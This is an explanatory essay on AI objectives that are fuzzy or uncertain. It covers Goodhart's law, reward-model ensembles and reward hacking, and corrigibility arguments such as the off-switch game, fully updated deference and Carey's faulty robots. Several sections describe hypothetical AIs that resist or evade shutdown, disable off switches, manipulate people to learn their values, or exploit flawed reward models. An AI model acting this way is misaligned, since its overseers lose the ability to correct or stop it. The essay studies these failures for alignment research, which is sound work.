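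When an AI recommends an option, its confidence also depends on the rule that turned the preferences into an objective. In the earlier comparison of four population policies, adding H's three views with her own weights favoured Q, and adding them with equal weights favoured R. An AI could be 99 per cent sure of both results, but it couldn't combine them into a probability that H wants Q unless someone had assigned probabilities to the rules. Those probabilities would express the designers' confidence in each rule as a way of serving H. It would be useful for the AI to report that Q wins under one rule and R under the other, so that whoever is responsible for the choice knows they have one to make.

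## What happens when the objective is optimised hard

A small error in an AI's objective may make no difference when the AI chooses between four policies, but when it searches through millions of plans, it is far more likely to find one that scores well because of the error. The harder a system optimises a flawed objective, the more of its apparent success can come from the flaws. This is why people who expect AI to become much more capable worry about Goodhart's law. Armstrong claimed in 2019 that the problem would disappear if an AI correctly modelled its makers' uncertainty, or the fuzziness of their aims.

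### A robot among unknown objects

Armstrong worked through the claim using the example of the robot that should infer, from a penalty for crushing a baby, that it shouldn't crush the vases either. The robot crosses a grid to reach a flag, losing 1 point for every turn and 100 for running over the baby.

Suppose the robot now meets six types of unfamiliar object. It estimates from a few labelled examples that people value about one object in six, and that crushing a valued object loses 10 points. Its best route takes 9 turns and runs over two of the objects, so its expected score is −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

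The makers' estimate of one in six may be wrong. In Armstrong's story they first guess one in twelve, raise it to one in nine after the robot crushes too many things they wanted to keep, and settle on one in six after hearing repeatedly that they guess too low. In hindsight they would value one in three. The robot notices that they always correct upward but never far enough, so it moves to one in three by itself.

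The table shows how this changes its route. The 9-turn route is Armstrong's, and the lengths of the other two are supplied for illustration.

| Share of objects that people value | 9 turns, two objects | 11 turns, one object | 15 turns, no objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | −10.7 | −11.8 | −15 |
| 1 in 6 | −12.3 | −12.7 | −15 |
| 1 in 3 | −15.7 | −14.3 | −15 |
| 1 in 2 | −19 | −16 | −15 |

A robot that used the makers' figure would expect −12.3 but get −15.7 on average. The robot that corrects the figure takes the longer route past one object and gets −14.3, as it expects.

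This robot has only one number to correct. Armstrong recognised that people can be wrong in ways nobody has yet described. Perhaps they value some objects only in pairs, or don't mind losing one vase as long as another survives. The AI would need a model that includes all such possibilities, even those its makers have never thought of. The objective in this example is also uncertain, since people can say afterwards whether they wanted the vase.

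In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong asked how much an AI could do with less information. Suppose a factory owner wants nails, but the factory's AI counts straight pieces of metal. If the AI considers any error in this measure exactly as likely as the opposite error, the errors cancel and it should maximise the count. If it also knows that maximising the count would leave the owner worse off than some default policy, more than half of the possible errors are ruled out, and the best plan is usually no longer the one that produces the most metal. A commenter replied that the AI could look for a different plan that produces nearly as much metal, because the failure of one extreme plan is little evidence about the others.

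### Four ways for a measure to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separate four problems that people group under the one name:

- **Regressional.** Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score.
- **Extremal.** A measure follows the goal in ordinary situations and departs from it in extreme ones.
- **Causal.** A measure goes up and down with the goal, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Cooling a thermometer doesn't treat a fever.
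- **Adversarial.** Somebody else exploits the measure for their own ends, like the manager who props up the share price.

Bayesian reasoning deals best with the regressional kind. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the measure adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. A plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, because on average half of its score is error. If another plan scores 3 on a more accurate measure, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5, its expected true value is 2.4. An AI that knows how accurate each measure is will therefore choose the plan with the lower score.

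The *AISC team report* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, generalises this point. A measure can be right on average for each plan and still overestimate the plan that scores highest, because the search favours plans whose scores are too high. An AI can avoid this by choosing the plan with the highest expected true value, given its score. If the AI's beliefs are right, its prediction for the chosen plan will be right on average. That plan may still turn out badly, but the AI couldn't have chosen better with what it knew.

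Such an AI will sometimes avoid the plans with the highest scores. In one of the team's examples, true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and some plans have much larger measurement errors than others. A plan's expected true value rises with its score at first, then falls back towards the average, because an enormous score is mostly a sign of an enormous error.

The effect of optimising hard depends on how common extreme errors are. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa point out that fewer than 1 per cent of normally distributed values that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. If errors are normally distributed, a very high score is therefore more likely to combine a fairly large error with a fairly high true value than to come from an extreme error alone. If the errors have a heavier tail, meaning that extreme ones are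 less rare, a very high score may consist almost entirely of error.

So the AI has to know how errors behave at the extremes, where it has the least data. If it gets this wrong, its estimate of a plan's expected value is only another imperfect measure, and optimising that estimate causes the same problem again. The AI could add uncertainty about its own beliefs, but the AI Safety Camp team doubted that this would help, since the original beliefs should already include everything the AI knows.

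### Demski's objections

The team took much of this from Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong's claim. Demski began with the intuition that if it is unsafe to optimise a utility function that is nearly right, a weighted sum of such functions shouldn't be much safer, because the sum is also only nearly right. At most, the sum might be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation before it fails.

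He also questioned the idea that maximising expected utility is the best anyone can do once they have quantified their uncertainty. Proofs that Bayesian learning works well usually assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. But the world is far more complicated than any set of hypotheses an AI can hold, and without realizability, the AI's beliefs may swing back and forth indefinitely as evidence comes in. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written for statisticians, similarly treats reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward model, as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model.

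Demski would rather have a guarantee of calibration that doesn't depend on realizability. If a calibrated AI finds that plans it rates above 0.99 have an average true value of 0.5, it lowers its ratings of those plans and might then prefer plans it rates at 0.989. Demski saw a similar correction in the robot that worked out that its makers tended to guess too low. But the AI has to see a number of such plans before it can correct for them, so calibration helps much more with regressional errors than with extreme plans it has hardly ever encountered.

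Even if one of the functions in the mixture is the true one, it may not have enough weight to matter. Suppose every function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w:

1. The AI could choose the true function's favourite plan, which scores at least w on the mixture. Whatever it chooses instead must score at least as much.
2. The other functions together can contribute at most 1 − w.
3. The true function must therefore contribute at least w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. Since its contribution is w times its score, its score is at least (2w − 1)/w.

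If the true function has a weight of 0.8, the AI's chosen plan is guaranteed to score at least 0.75 on it. With a weight of 0.6, the guaranteed score falls to a third. At a weight of one half or below, the AI may choose a plan with the lowest possible score on the true function. Demski expected most cases to turn out better than this, because functions that fit the same evidence about people should agree on many things.

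### Five functions and two plans

Suppose an AI has five utility functions with equal weights and has to choose between two plans.

| Plan | Functions 1 to 4 | Function 5 | Equal mixture | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Extreme | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the mixture chooses the extreme plan, while one that maximises the minimum chooses the safe plan. An AI that maximises a smooth minimum also chooses the safe plan if β is above about 1.

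If the objective is uncertain, one of the five functions is right and the AI doesn't know which. The extreme plan then has an 80 per cent chance of a perfect result and a 20 per cent chance of total failure. Someone who would refuse that gamble probably thinks total failure is worse than its score of 0 implies. If total failure scored below −0.5, the safe plan would have the higher expected score under the mixture too. The AI should also try to find out which function is right before it acts. If it succeeds, it will choose the extreme plan four times in five and the safe plan otherwise, for an expected score of 0.94.

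If the objective is fuzzy, the outcome of the extreme plan is certain. The fifth function might measure friendship, and the others different things that the person cares about. The extreme plan would then destroy friendship and provide as much as possible of everything else. Asking the person questions would not reveal that friendship didn't matter. If the equal mixture is the right objective, the extreme plan is better, so the AI has not made a mistake. Anyone who finds this unacceptable is objecting to the designers' decision to add the functions together.

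Demski's argument about weights refers to a "true" function, so it is easiest to understand in terms of uncertainty. But he doubted that people have a true function, and wrote that without one it isn't clear how to even ask how well the AI has done.

A commenter thought that an AI would hardly ever choose the extreme plan, because if even one plausible function gave the plan a very low score, the AI would have good reason to check with a person first. Demski answered that an AI can only give up so much to get information. It won't take people apart atom by atom to settle ever finer details of their preferences. At some point it will be left with functions that it can't distinguish using its evidence, and it will then optimise their mixture as hard as it can. An AI with a fuzzy objective and fixed weights is in that position from the start.

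Demski also explained why a powerful search might lead to extreme plans. The functions give similar ratings to familiar plans, because the AI learned the functions from people's feedback on such plans. Their ratings differ much more for unfamiliar plans, and there are far more of those. One unfamiliar plan may be rated above any familiar plan by most of the functions but rated as terrible by one. The AI could still choose that plan, even though it hasn't ruled out the function that gave the low rating, because the high ratings from the others outweigh it.

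The commenter suggested that the true function needn't be on the list, as long as some function on the list would veto whatever the true one would veto. This is a weaker assumption than realizability, but it only helps if one low score is enough to reject a plan, as it is under the minimum. In the mixture, a plan can be chosen even though function 5 gives it the lowest possible score.

### Armstrong's answers

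Armstrong replied that if his procedure for synthesising preferences defines the right utility function, that function is realizable by definition, provided the AI considers enough candidates to include every possible result. This answers the objection by making the procedure's result the target. A procedure that overlooked friendship would still have an exact result, and an AI could find it, optimise it, and produce a world without friends. Armstrong also thought that the designers needn't foresee every problem if they gave the AI an objective by which it would recognise a problem when one came up.

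He replied that the argument about weights holds only if value is roughly proportional to resources. If an outcome becomes terrible as soon as one essential thing is missing, and the functions reflect this, an AI will protect each thing that might be essential. He referred Demski to an earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, which contains a model of this.

In the model, an AI has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, and the value of each is the square root of what the AI spends on it. People care about five known variables and about 100 of the others, but the AI doesn't know which 100. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning that the same value costs 40 times as much. If 40 of them are stiff, these rules lead to the following values:

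| What the AI maximises | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown one | Each stiff one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| The expected average of everything people care about | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| The expected minimum of everything people care about | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Adding the unknown variables to the average makes the AI devote some resources to most of them, but it still almost ignores the stiff ones, although the chance that people care about at least one of these is nearly 99 per cent. Using the minimum instead makes it look after all of them, but the five variables that people definitely care about fall from 8.3 to 0.62. That sacrifice is reasonable if losing one thing would ruin the rest, but otherwise it is very large. Armstrong noted that a soft minimum would allow less conservative trade-offs. He also admitted that the AI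 in his model starts with a complete list of what might matter, which no real AI would have.

Demski was not persuaded on either point. He thought that methods that don't assume realizability would be more robust, partly because an AI may not be able to consider a big enough set of candidates, and partly because "humans don't really have a utility function, not exactly". He agreed that the argument about weights needed a further assumption, but he would have looked for it in how the AI learns the functions rather than in how value depends on resources. He argued that if all the candidates generalise from the same data, it should be hard to satisfy most of them and completely fail one, though he conceded that this wasn't quite enough. Armstrong now said it was unclear whether extra information could remove the Goodhart problem completely, a weaker claim than he had made two months earlier.

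### When it is right to ignore a function

Later that year, Armstrong (2019) argued in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some behaviour that looks like Goodhart's law is harmless. In his example, a robot can stand on a left square, a right square or the one between them. One reward function gives it a point for each turn on the left square, and another gives a point for each turn on the right. The robot thinks the first is 50.1 per cent likely to be correct and the second 49.9 per cent. Its best policy is to go to the left square and stay there forever.

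This seems unfair to the function that rewards the right square. But suppose someone who favoured that function had to choose a policy for the robot before learning which function would come out as more likely. They would also tell it to pick one side and stay, because a robot that goes back and forth wastes turns in the middle. In Armstrong's view, we find such results alarming because we know things about our values that the example leaves out. He listed four conditions under which an AI wouldn't have much to fear from Goodhart's law:

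- It maximises the weighted mixture and not just the most likely function.
- The right function is among the candidates, and the AI doesn't mark it down for being complicated.
- The functions are on a common scale, so that it doesn't favour whichever is easiest to score highly on.
- The functions include any diminishing returns. If each further turn on a square is worth a little less than the one before, the robot keeps returning to both.

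He thought the second condition was the hardest to meet. When the conditions fail, the outcome depends largely on whether the functions conflict. If the robot could reach a square worth 0.7 under the first function and 0.5 under the second, it would stay there, since that square scores 0.60 under the mixture and the left square scores 0.50. But a square worth 1.5 under the first function and −0.1 under the second would score 0.70, and the robot would choose it even though it is actively harmful under the second function.

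Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that the post assumes the AI can learn nothing more about its reward, and Armstrong agreed. That assumption is wrong for an uncertain objective that the AI can still ask about, though it holds for a fuzzy one. But the argument about fairness doesn't work for a fuzzy objective. If a person partly values the right square and partly the left, the two values never had an equal chance of being satisfied, and the robot neglects 49.9 per cent of what she values.

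Armstrong later argued against taking a hard minimum in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), because it ignores anything designers know about trade-offs. If an outcome depends on a trillion trillion variables and it is slightly bad for one of them to fall below zero, an AI that maximises the minimum will give up almost any benefit to prevent that. He argued that any good reason for using the minimum is also a reason to rewrite the functions. For example, if the loss of friendship would ruin everything else, the designers should build that into functions 1 to 4, which would then no longer give the extreme plan a score of 1.

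By this time he had also accepted that if the AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no weighting of the two will make it promote happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong category does similar damage, for instance if designers treat something essential as one good among many. Misestimating how many variables matter usually does much less harm. A commenter added that the worst case deserves more attention when an opponent chooses it, as when someone has laid mines along every road and the driver can't predict where.

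### Limiting the search

Demski thought that adversarial cases called for some randomness, and gave quantilization as an example. In this method, which Taylor proposed, the AI starts from a base distribution of actions that its designers consider fairly safe, such as the actions a person might take in its place. It ranks these actions by its objective and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1 per cent.

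This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one in a million actions drawn from that distribution would be disastrous, the AI has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous action in each decision, even if its objective ranks all the disastrous actions at the top. An AI that maximised the same objective would then choose one every time. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the first AI's risk of choosing at least one disastrous action could still reach nearly 10 per cent.

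The designers can pick a smaller fraction when they are more confident in the objective. Demski liked this because he doubted that any imperfect description of uncertainty could justify unlimited optimisation. A commenter objected that even the best 1 per cent of all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms would be mostly worthless. Demski replied that the base distribution covers actions, such as the motor commands a robot might send, not arrangements of atoms.

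Quantilization doesn't require an exact objective, so it can limit the damage from a badly chosen mixture as well as from a wrong guess. It does this by giving up most of the benefit of a powerful search, and it depends on the base distribution being safe. The AI Safety Camp team set out to study such methods but had no empirical results when it published its report.

### Tests with reward models

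Developers of language models face a small version of the choice between the mixture and the minimum. They can train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same human preferences and combine their scores. They then optimise the combined score, either by generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one or by training the language model with reinforcement learning.

The first systematic tests date from 2023. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its judgements. In one condition they reversed a quarter of the judgements, since human annotators often disagree about that much. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. With the noisy judgements, picking by the average of the five scores eventually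 gave worse responses, as scored by the large model, as the number of responses grew. Using the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, prevented this decline. In reinforcement learning, preventing it with these two conservative rules also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

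*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences, and its findings were less favourable. Averaging was usually best or close to it, and taking the minimum was worse overall, though conservative rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on a task of summarising posts. How the ensemble was built mattered more than the rule for combining its scores. On the summarising task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time on average. Averaging five models that shared their initial training raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five with separate initial training raised it to 90 per cent.

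No ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long. Training for factual accuracy instead taught the model to write short summaries with few numbers. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes high scores. Taking the minimum score lets a single function block a plan by scoring it low, as function 5 does with the extreme plan, but it doesn't help when every function scores the plan highly.

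Later designs were mostly meant to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers, and others that merge the members into a single model. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about initial training, members that share most of a network are likely to share many of its mistakes.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the smooth minimum, which runs from the average to the minimum, also covers the penalty rule that Coste and colleagues tested. When the scores follow a normal distribution, the smooth minimum equals the average minus a multiple of the variance. The extreme plan's scores are far from normal, with an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. Subtracting half the variance gives the plan 0.72, so it still beats the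 safe plan. Subtracting the full variance gives it 0.64, and it loses. Subtracting six times the variance gives it −0.16, which is lower than the score it gets from any of the five functions.

Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments, and they stress that the penalty is useful only if the estimated variance reflects real uncertainty. They also derive an optimistic version of the formula, in which uncertainty raises a response's score. Designers therefore need a reason beyond uncertainty to be cautious, which here is that optimisation will exploit the reward model's errors. Caution can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models first trained conservatively on a fixed data set could exploit their reward models more when training continued online.

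Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble can help. If J judges make errors of the same variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 60 per cent of one judge's variance, and adding more judges never brings it below 50 per cent. Afrin and Shihab also prove an upper limit on how much the ensemble overrates, on average, the response it selects from K candidates. Apart from any constant bias for the prompt, the limit grows with the square root of log K, so searching 10,000 candidates instead of 10 doubles it.

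They also show that developers can't detect a shared error from the judges' scores. If five judges all give a long answer 0.9, it may be worth 0.9, or it may be worth 0.5 and all five may overrate it by 0.4. The scores, and therefore the level of disagreement, are the same in both cases. To tell the difference, developers need an outside standard, and preferably two with unrelated errors, because with only one they can't distinguish its errors from errors the judges share. For code, one standard might be a program that checks whether it works. For an answer about population ethics from someone like H, who has no settled view, developers would have to choose the standard before they could call any of the scores an error.

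## Whether a system with a fuzzy or uncertain objective accepts correction

Developers who find that an AI is pursuing the wrong objective will want to switch it off or give it a different one. An AI with a fixed objective has a reason to stop them, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Russell hoped that uncertainty about the objective would remove this reason. His argument depends on the AI learning something from the person who tries to switch it off. An AI has nothing to learn from her if its objective is fuzzy and the weights are settled, but an AI with an uncertain objective may decide that it can learn more by staying on.

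### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the argument as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. She can judge the action when the robot proposes it, but she couldn't have written down her utility function in advance, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and has three options:

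- It can act at once, bypassing her. The result is worth U.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and otherwise presses the switch. As an invented example, suppose the robot sees a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she will stop the action if it is bad. The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving the switch alone. Even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting at once is worth 9.8.

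In general, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

In the example, the gain is the smaller of 7 and 3. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. It is a value of information, since the person's decision reveals whether U is positive.

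This works only if her decision depends on U. If lightning had a 30 per cent chance of disabling the robot while it waited, regardless of how good the action was, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the robot should act at once.

A fuzzy objective can make the person's decision as uninformative as the lightning. Suppose the action scores 10 on one thing she cares about and −10 on another, she has no exact ranking of the two, and the designers have fixed their weights at 0.7 and 0.3. The action is then worth exactly 4. If her decision depends on how the robot words its announcement, and there is a 30 per cent chance that she will press the switch, waiting is again worth 2.8. If she judged the action by the designers' weights, she would always allow it, and the robot would neither gain nor lose by waiting.

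### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is likely to press the switch for no good reason.

Suppose the person in the first example makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 30 per cent, the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure wouldn't defer to a person who is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

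For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the formula

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term on the right is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. The term on the left is what it gains because her decisions depend on U. With a fuzzy objective and fixed weights, the robot knows U exactly, so σ² is zero and the gain disappears.

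Designers can't solve this by making the robot uncertain about everything. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, replaced the robot's assumed beliefs with beliefs that it learns from a person's stated preferences. In their example, the person compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and a statistical model estimates her taste and how uncertain that estimate is. If she is fully rational, the robot always leaves her in control. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves her in control only when it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. A standard neural network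 that outputs a single prediction doesn't represent this uncertainty.

This matters for fuzzy preferences because someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look less than fully rational to the robot, as Benavoli and colleagues prove in their later paper. A robot that looks for an exact preference when she has none therefore has less reason to defer to her.

### Fully updated deference

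The off-switch game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it could from them, and then decide. Arbital calls this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference.

Arbital describes an AI that considers three utility functions possible and has begun to optimise the first. When its programmers move towards the shutdown button, the AI concludes that the first function was wrong and that each of the other two now has a probability of one half. It could guess which of the two is right and optimise it, optimise the current mixture of both, or shut down and leave people to pursue whichever function is theirs.

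Suppose a compromise between the two functions scores 0.5 on each. People acting on the true function would score 0.8 on it and 0 on the other, while an AI that knew the true function would score 0.95 and 0. These scores are invented. The last column shows the case where both functions matter equally and neither is the true one.

| What the AI does | Uncertain objective | Fuzzy objective, equal weights |
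|---|---|---|
| Optimises one function, picked at random | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Optimises the current mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shuts down and leaves people to act | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns more, then acts | 0.95 | 0.5 |

If the table stopped at the third row, the AI with an uncertain objective would shut down, even though it is better at optimising than people are. Arbital's general condition for this is

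½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where m is the outcome of optimising the mixture, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were the true function. The condition fails if the functions are easy to satisfy together. If one counts paperclips and the other counts staples, a universe filled with half of each would probably score higher than anything people would do. But a realistic AI would have many more than two candidates. If a thousand functions were equally likely and no outcome served more than one of them, people would need to reach only slightly more than a thousandth of the AI's best score.

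The answer is different in the fourth row, where the AI does best by preventing the shutdown, studying people until it knows which function is theirs, and then optimising that function itself. It would shut down only if the penalty for resisting were more than 0.15. It can resist before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will later be able to do better than people.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe it can't find out which function is right. Arbital points out that this undermines the AI's reason for shutting down. The AI expects people to do well because they will act on the true function, and if they do, it can learn the function by watching them. If people would behave the same way whichever function was true, and that behaviour did reasonably well on both, the AI could probably find something that did even better on both.

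If no observation could resolve the uncertainty, the AI would maximise the average of the candidate utility functions, as if that average were its fixed utility function. An AI with a fuzzy objective and fixed weights has a fixed utility function from the start. In the table, shutting down scores 0.4 because people would serve one function well and neglect the other. If people pursued the compromise instead, the AI would prefer to shut down only if they were better at pursuing it than the AI was.

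A partly fuzzy objective gives the AI some reason to defer. Suppose one function deserves more weight, and people know which one and would pursue it. If its weight is w, shutting down scores 0.8w, which beats the compromise when w is above 0.625. At a weight of 0.8, shutting down scores 0.64. But if the AI learned the weight first, its own score would rise to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so staying on would still score higher than shutting down.

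### Taylor's models of the person

Taylor's analysis, which Dai had recommended to Armstrong, asked whether a different model of the person would make an AI corrigible. She went through several, all of which assume that a person rationally maximises a utility function:

- **The person knows her utility function and knows about the AI.** The AI expects her to write the function down for it, which no real person could do.
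- **She knows the function but doesn't know about the AI.** The AI learns from her behaviour, and it may stage moral dilemmas for her because her reactions would be informative.
- **The AI can look inside her.** It may take her brain apart, literally or figuratively, and after that it has no further use for her.
- **She is uncertain about her own function and can't learn more.** The AI optimises a weighted average, much as if she knew the function.
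- **She is uncertain but gradually learns.** The AI keeps her alive as what Taylor calls a "morality sensor", and may manipulate her to make her a better one.

None of these AIs would let people correct a mistake in how it learns. Armstrong's fuzzy objective avoids Taylor's assumption that people have a utility function, but once designers give it fixed weights, the AI is in much the same position as the one in her fourth case.

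One commenter on Taylor's post thought an AI could learn corrigible behaviour directly, since it isn't hard to learn that people would rather correct an AI than have it dismantle them to predict their corrections. The commenter said the puzzle was how to combine this with an AI that cares only about people's ultimate aims. Another commenter suggested making the AI indifferent to what it learns, so that it wouldn't try to turn people into better sensors.

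Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* says that uncertainty about its objective does not make an AI see itself as its designers do, as a system that may contain errors they haven't anticipated. These could include errors in the formula linking its utility function to the designers. If the designers represent this doubt as another probability distribution, the AI averages over it and maximises as before. The article suggests that corrigibility may have a simple core that would be the same if aliens were building the AI, but says it is doubtful that anyone could test it well enough at low levels of intelligence to trust it at higher ones.

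### Whether the prior is to blame

A contributor to LessWrong replied to Arbital that the example depends on a mistaken prior, which gives no probability to the function that people actually have. If the prior includes that function and the AI reasons well, it refuses to shut down only when staying on is in fact better for people. If the AI is mistaken about this, more capable AIs should make the mistake less often. One commenter objected that what counts as a mistake depends partly on the AI's objective, so greater capability wouldn't correct it. The contributor conceded that developers might select AIs for taking effective actions even if this made their beliefs less accurate, but considered that a separate problem.

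Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that uncertainty doesn't produce corrigibility once the AI has learned from all the evidence. Designers would still need a learning procedure that eventually gives the right answer. Many researchers think this is very hard, and they want corrigibility so that they won't have to get the procedure exactly right. Christiano therefore thought that uncertainty doesn't let anyone avoid the hard part of learning values. He saw more hope for uncertainty as a stopgap. As he understood Russell's view, cognitive science might improve quickly enough that designers always had a model of people that was adequate for the AIs of the day.

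Russell gave his own reply in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should shut down because it doesn't know the colour. Instead, it asks them, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

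Russell answered that an AI could be certain that its objective was to make paperclips only if its designers had ruled out every other objective in advance. If the prior excluded the true objective but included one that differed from it by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky replied that the AI needn't be certain, because it stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering. He expected that any learning rule people now know how to state would leave it with an average objective far from human values. If someone did find a perfect rule, the AI would be safe to leave in charge, but it still wouldn't let anyone change the rule.

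Russell also pointed out that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action. Under the off-switch theorem, the AI should announce this action and let people object unless it is certain that they would agree. This reply works if the AI treats an objection as evidence that its learning may go wrong. Suppose the AI assigns a 10 per cent chance to its learning leading to a result worth 0, and thinks people would press the switch only in that case. When they reach for the switch, the AI expects a value of 0 from staying on and 0.8 from shutting down, so it shuts down.

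To believe this, the AI needs a standard by which its fully informed conclusion could still be wrong. In Arbital's version, the AI treats the attempted shutdown as more evidence, updates on it, and trusts the new conclusion. Arbital compares the required belief to a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells someone that whichever of two cities they choose will be the wrong one. Nobody has yet turned the comparison into a design.

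Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. A fuzzy preference makes this more likely. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether she has one. If she has none, even a prior that covers every possible utility function excludes the truth, so realizability fails. Designers could avoid this by defining the target as the result of a fixed procedure, as Armstrong proposed, but the AI would then have no reason to let them revise the procedure.

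### Carey's faulty robots

Programmers can also make a mistake in an otherwise correct model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested how a single such mistake affects deference in assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. A programmer has a 10 per cent chance of having written 2 + 52θ by mistake. A robot with this error calculates the risky action's value as either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5 per cent of cases this leads to a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up.

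Carey then adds a shutdown button in several ways:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Ignores it | Negative |
| The button overrides the robot | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The button overrides it, but the robot can take a route where the button doesn't work | Takes that route | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
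| As above, with a reward equal to what the robot would gain by continuing | Takes the other route if it gains even slightly by doing so | Positive or negative, depending on the route |

The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and learns from the person, as the theory requires, but the theory fails because the error is outside the part of the model that the robot is uncertain about. The last design works if going around the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if the robot gains slightly from doing so, for instance by using the button's parts for something else.

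Under one proposal, a robot follows a person's orders for a trial period and starts acting on its own judgement only if its model predicts those orders accurately. This test can miss errors. Carey imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts that the person will take this action, which she always does, so it passes the test. Afterwards it always performs the bad version. If the good version was shutting down, the robot could ignore every later order to shut down.

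Carey concludes that people need a small shutdown module whose code they can check thoroughly and which works even when other parts of the system are wrong. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Such a module would be just as useful with a fuzzy objective, because designers can leave a function out of the mixture or later regret the weights they chose.

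### Dai's objection to permanent fuzziness

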